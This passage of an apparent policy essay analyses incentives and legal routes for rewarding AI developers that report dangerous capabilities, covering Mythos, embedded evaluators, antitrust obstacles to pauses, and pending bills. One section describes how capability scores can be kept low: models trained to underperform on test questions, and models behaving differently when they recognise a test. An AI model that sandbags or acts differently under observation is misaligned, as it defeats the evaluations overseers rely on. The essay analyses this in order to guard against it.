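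The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws made public across 21 large organisations was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had just funded a much larger search by offering free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the flaws with the same funding. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, whose maintainers had already searched the code with other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

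Epoch AI also explains why well-informed people disagreed. Some early comparisons used a version of Mythos saved before training finished, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Mythos also did better when AISI tested a newer version in May, a month after its first report.

If Anthropic had filed its April announcement as a capability finding, officials could have confirmed its claims about exploiting flaws and left open how much Mythos had improved at finding them. They would have had no grounds for a penalty. Anthropic's nine-week wait before general sales also counts against the idea that the warning was only an advertisement, though the wait may have cost it little. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin was "50/50" on the question, after earlier making an alarmed video about the model. That is a reasonable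 position on the public reaction, some of which went well beyond what Anthropic had shown.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Many researchers accused it of seeking publicity. Two graduate students built a similar model by August, and OpenAI released the full version in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of evidence may mean that the warning was excessive, or that the delay gave others time to prepare.

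GPT-2 had the capabilities OpenAI reported, but the forecast of harm was doubtful, and no test could have settled it in February 2019. An authority should therefore base its reward on measured capability and leave predictions about the consequences to its own experts. It also has to consider the effect of repeated alarms. Alaga and Schuett worry that warnings about capabilities that prove harmless will make people less willing to believe a justified warning later.

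### Repeating the test

The most direct check on an exaggerated report is to have another team repeat the tests. The team can repeat hacking tests quickly if it has access to the model, as AISI showed in April. Epoch AI, working from public evidence, took nine weeks. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons may take longer if they involve laboratory work or trials with human volunteers.

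A successful replication is strong evidence, but a failed one may only mean that the second team didn't try hard enough. For example, a team that gave Mythos a tenth of the tokens AISI did could wrongly conclude that the developer had exaggerated. Outside experts can also underestimate how fast a whole field is progressing. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later, it cut that figure to 4.7 months.

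Replication would not catch a developer that deliberately trained a dangerous capability into a model so that it could report it, because the finding would be true and the second team would confirm it. Somebody would have to look at the training records to discover what the developer had done.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company and can examine its models, records and decisions. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised them much the same access as employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work with that access and would publish its results.

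OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. Their access is much narrower than an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, complaining that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme fell short of what Altman had promised.

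Some of the terms would badly weaken a check on capability reports. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. Capability findings would usually concern unreleased models like this. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full results, but a government authority has no right to see them. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

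The current projects are also slow for this purpose. Transluce's lasts six weeks, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Permanently embedded evaluators could check a report in days because they would already know the company's systems. They could also see whether the developer had run the same test ten times and reported only the most alarming result.

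Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific claims about safety. The method would work equally well on a claim of danger, but evaluators would need to expect such claims, and people whose job is to find hidden risks may be slow to suspect a company of inventing one.

An evaluator that depends on a developer's money might be reluctant to contradict it, whether the developer overstates or understates a capability, so a reward scheme should pay its evaluators from public funds or a levy on all developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and office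 space. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Even with good access, an evaluator can make lying riskier but can't yet guarantee that a report is honest. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels and consider the top two unachievable with present techniques. In their scheme, auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

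### Rewards that officials can take back

Paying the reward only after the report is confirmed removes most of the gain for a developer that lies to get the reward, but it doesn't deter one that lies to delay its rivals. An honest developer loses little if the wait is short.

The restrictions on rivals therefore have to be provisional too. Suppose each of three rivals would lose $18.5 million in sales a day, the earlier guess at what a new model brings in, and the reporting developer would pick up a tenth of those sales. A false report that stopped all three for six months would bring that developer about $1 billion. If the first order lasted only 14 days and officials renewed it only after an outside team had confirmed the finding, the gain would fall to about $78 million. Fourteen days would be too short for some biological tests, so the outside team should be able to ask for more time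 if its early results support the report.

The authority could also require the reporter to post a bond to compensate its rivals if the finding fails, as American courts often do when a company wants an urgent order against a competitor. Rivals could be compensated without proof of bad faith, so honest developers whose findings fail would also have to pay, and with a 30% failure rate the bond would have to be small.

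Penalties for knowingly false reports take the longest to impose. ViroPharma's case suggests that an investigation could take years, by which time several generations of models would have been replaced. A penalty can still deter a lie if the company expects to pay it eventually, and employees can speed up the investigation by reporting what they know. Alaga and Schuett point out that a fake finding would probably need the cooperation of several teams, and any member of those teams could report it. Protecting whistleblowers therefore helps against exaggeration as well as concealment.

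### The lie in the other direction

Most of these checks begin when a developer reports something, so they miss a developer that understates what its model can do. Most companies are also more tempted to understate than to exaggerate, because an exaggerated report leads to restrictions on the company that files it, while a company that scores just below the threshold can keep selling.

A company can keep a score low without falsifying anything by giving the model poor tools, stopping the test early, or training the model to do badly on the questions testers use. The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so examining only the final version before release could not have caught it.

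Alaga and Schuett recommend keeping some test questions secret and checking that the model on sale is the one the testers saw. They note that outside testers in 2023 examined a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released. An authority could also send its replication team to developers that have reported nothing, choosing some at random and others because their scores are suspiciously close to the threshold. Embedded evaluators would help most here, because they can find tests the company ran but never mentioned.

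## Who has the legal power to restrict rivals and reward the reporter?

It takes legal power to stop several companies because of one company's finding and then reward the company that reported it. Frontier developers could try to do this by contract, without an authority. A government could use the powers it already has, one case at a time, as American officials did in 2026. Or a legislature could write the trigger, the equal restrictions and the reward into a statute.

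### A pause by agreement

Antitrust law is the main obstacle to a contract. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, "per se", meaning without considering why the companies made them. The antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might condemn a coordinated pause per se, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

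A safety purpose might not make the agreement legal. Even under the rule of reason, the companies would have to persuade a court that safety counts as a benefit to competition. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never dealt with them. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what federal officials decide.

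The risk depends on the form of the pause, and Felstead compares several of the versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed. A developer that pauses on its own under public pressure faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A contract among developers carries the most risk. Felstead considers it "more defensible" for each developer to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, but this is still risky because one company's failed test would keep other companies' products off the market, much as a direct agreement would.

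This is a problem for Alaga and Schuett, who favoured the shared auditor for now. Felstead also points out that the terms that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for leaving, would also prove an agreement in court. A reward for the first reporter would be another such term. Developers also have little to offer as a reward, since they can't shorten a government review or protect one another from lawsuits by the public. They could pay the reporter, but an antitrust lawyer would see a serious problem with competitors paying a company that has just stopped selling its best model.

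A statute requiring developers to stop at a specified threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable than they would be under competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

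*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the leading companies to slow down together, and leaders of the other three responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the responses as acceptance. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark to show that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's to show that they went ahead anyway. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

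A signed contract to pause would be much easier to challenge than these statements, because publicly agreeing with an essay falls well short of promising to stop. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They argue in part that Congress has granted no exemption and no agency has compelled the slowdown. By that reasoning, a government-ordered pause would be lawful.

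### The argument over a waiver

The plaintiffs sued six days after Amodei's essay appeared, which helps explain why some lawyers want Congress to act. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could publish guidance on safety work, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that this would not protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims. Companies can also ask officials about a plan in advance, but a reply often takes months. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has testified that antitrust concerns kept its members from discussing how to counter "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. If companies are too nervous to discuss how to prevent Chinese copying, they are unlikely to negotiate a joint pause.

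The article supports the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which a Democrat and a Republican in each chamber of Congress introduced on 23 July. The bill would protect companies that share information about certain serious AI risks or coordinate delays in developing or releasing models to reduce them. The companies would have to notify the Department of Justice before a coordinated delay. Companies that were sued would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address one of the listed risks. The department could still ask a court to stop the companies. The article describes abuse as highly unlikely, but the people who wrote it advised the bill's sponsors and aren't neutral.

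Felstead suggested a smaller change in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). An existing law on joint research guarantees registered projects the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could add a temporary exception to that exclusion for pauses linked to a specific danger. The Senate has come close to a narrow antitrust exemption before. Gold reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators at one stage secured one in this year's defence legislation.

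Opponents distrust the companies' motives. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration described the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as digging a moat against competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask both for safety rules and for permission to agree on limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and prefer structured safety talks. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint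 safety work than either side assumes.

The distrust is reasonable, since a market leader can profit from a freeze that delays a rival's better model. But the two sides are partly arguing about different requests. Amodei asked for a waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations", whereas Law360 describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Under the narrower waiver, companies could compare test results but couldn't agree to a freeze.

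Even the broader exemption would meet only part of a first reporter's needs, because it would allow rivals to stop but not require them to. The rival with the most to gain from carrying on would be the least likely to join. The July bill protects only companies that act exclusively to reduce a risk, so if an agreement included a clause meant to preserve the reporter's lead, everyone in it might lose that protection.

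### Orders and requests, one company at a time

A government can restrict companies that would never agree to a pause. In 2026, American officials used one compulsory power, the export controls that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Otherwise they relied on requests, such as one to limit GPT-5.6. Pre-launch reviews were also voluntary and lasted up to 30 days, although officials had reportedly considered 90. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the unpublished framework for these reviews came out of a White House meeting with leading companies in August.

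Export controls are a poor tool for restricting companies equally. They limit who may use a technology, so identical orders can cause companies very different losses. The June order did not stop Anthropic from training models, and American customers lost access only because the company could not check nationalities. A rival that already checked its customers' nationalities would have lost its foreign customers and its foreign employees' access, but could have kept selling to Americans.

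Requests can be better tailored, but a company may refuse them or fear being the only one to accept. In an example from Just Security, several developers are each willing to let officials examine a model for more than 30 days, but worry that a competitor would use the extra time to get ahead. If they agreed to wait together, that agreement would raise the antitrust problem again.

Officials who act case by case would also struggle to promise equal treatment in advance. The official who makes the promise may leave, or the next rival may be a company whose models the government depends on. A developer that wasn't at the August meeting couldn't read the framework to estimate what it would lose by reporting.

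The earlier example gives a rough price for that uncertainty. Restrictions cost the reporter 90 if it stops alone and 60 if its rival stops too, and there is a 25% chance that the rival will soon report the same capability. Let *e* be the chance that officials extend the restrictions from the reporter to the other developer. Reporting then costs 60*e* + 90(1 − *e*) on average. Staying silent costs 0.25 × 60*e* = 15*e*, because a rival's report hurts a silent developer only if officials extend the restrictions to it. Ignoring whatever the silent developer gains if its rival has to stop alone, the reward must exceed

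60*e* + 90(1 − *e*) − 15*e* = 90 − 45*e*.

A developer that is certain of equal treatment needs a reward of 45. One that thinks equal treatment has a 50% chance needs 67.5, and one that doesn't believe in it at all needs 90. A promise of equal treatment that the developer fully believes therefore halves the reward the authority has to pay.

The great advantage of acting case by case is speed. The Commerce Department issued its order three days after Fable 5 went on sale. When companies were afraid to share information about cyberattacks, federal agencies published guidance to reassure them in April 2014, but Congress did not pass a law until December 2015, 20 months later. At the rate the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of hacking task that AI can complete would grow about 19-fold in 20 months. Officials with discretion can also respond to a danger that no legislator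 foresaw. That is a reason for a statute to leave them some say over what counts as dangerous, even if it fixes who has to stop.

Without a new law, officials could still reward the reporter in some ways, such as publicly crediting it or testing its safeguards before anyone else's. But they couldn't shield it from subscribers, other private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, for the same reason that federal antitrust guidance can't. After OpenAI's July disclosure, 15 states demanded an explanation, which suggests that the lack of this protection would matter most to a reporter.

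### What current laws and bills provide

Legislators can already decide in advance which companies a restriction would cover. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A triggered restriction could use a similar threshold. Officials would then need evidence of danger from one developer's model and only a measure of computing from the rest.

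None of the following laws and proposals appears to combine such a restriction with a reward:

| Law or proposal | Must a developer report a capability finding? | Can it bind rivals? | Does reporting first earn anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Partly, through summaries of some risk assessments | No | None found |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Much as in California | No | None found |
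| **EU Code of Practice** | Yes, in a report on the model's risks | Not because of another company's finding | None found |
| **White House accord** | Only within the company | No | None found |
| **July antitrust bill** | No, only notice of a coordinated delay | No, rivals choose whether to join | None found |
| **Anthropic's draft bill** | Outside evaluators must report imminent risks | Only through a court order against each model | None found |

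SB 53 has one provision that resembles a triggered restriction. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised in its framework to pause at a certain threshold would have to do so, but its rivals would be bound only by their own frameworks. The fine is also small. If a new model brings in $18.5 million a day, as guessed earlier, $1 million is less than an hour and a half of sales. And because the company with the strictest framework takes on the most legal risk, companies have a reason to write vague ones.

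The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and sets a deadline of 72 hours, rather than 15 days, for reporting most incidents. Illinois has also followed California's model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies disclosing how they manage risks and public bodies checking those disclosures. A law with that purpose could supply the report that triggers a restriction, but a legislature would have to add the restriction.

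Europe has gone further. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, while Meta must show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way. Signatories must evaluate their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and report the risks to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. This gives the Commission power over a rival's product, but it must make a case against each model and can act only within the European market.

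The White House accord of September 2026 is much weaker. Its signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, to give an internal team responsibility for those controls, and to hire an outside auditor. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. A law requiring those four steps would produce better records of capability findings, but it wouldn't oblige one company to stop because of what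 another had found.

Two other congressional proposals contain useful provisions. The House bill of June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and the bipartisan proposal that followed the Hugging Face break-in would let officials order a dangerous model shut down. Together, they would allow a report to lead to a shutdown order. But they might not let officials restrict a rival whose model nobody had yet shown to be dangerous, which is the rival a first reporter worries about.

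### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their advanced models. The evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the department about any imminent risk of a kind the bill covers. Commerce officials could then ask a federal judge to order the model suspended.

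The judge would need evidence of a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model under the framework, although the government might have other legal powers.

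This procedure would make equal restrictions very hard to obtain. A developer that reported a dangerous capability would give officials much of the evidence they needed against its own model and hardly any against its rivals' models. A rival four months behind might not have the capability yet, so officials could not call the risk from its model imminent. If officials had a 30% chance of winning an order against each of three rivals, and the cases were independent, the chance of stopping all three would be under 3%. The true figure would be higher, because similar models would produce similar evidence, but a developer could not count on it. With a single rival and the same 30% chance, the necessary reward under the formula above is 76.5, compared with 45 under guaranteed equal treatment.

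The high standard of proof would make it harder for a company to get its competitors restricted by exaggerating a report, and it would protect companies from unexplained orders like the one in June. It might also make reporting less risky for developers. A developer that found a dangerous capability in a well-guarded, unreleased model could argue that nobody was in imminent danger, and might face no restriction. But then its rivals would face none either, and officials would know about the capability without being able to do much about it.

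Congress could still require a judge's ruling but have officials prove only that one developer's model had crossed a threshold. The statute would then briefly bar every developer above a set level of computing from releasing new models. Each rival could resume releases once outside evaluators tested its model for the same capability and found it below the threshold. Officials would need to win one case instead of four, and a company with a harmless model would lose only the time the test took. The same statute would have to protect the reporter from lawsuits, because neither the judge nor the Commerce Department could grant that protection alone.
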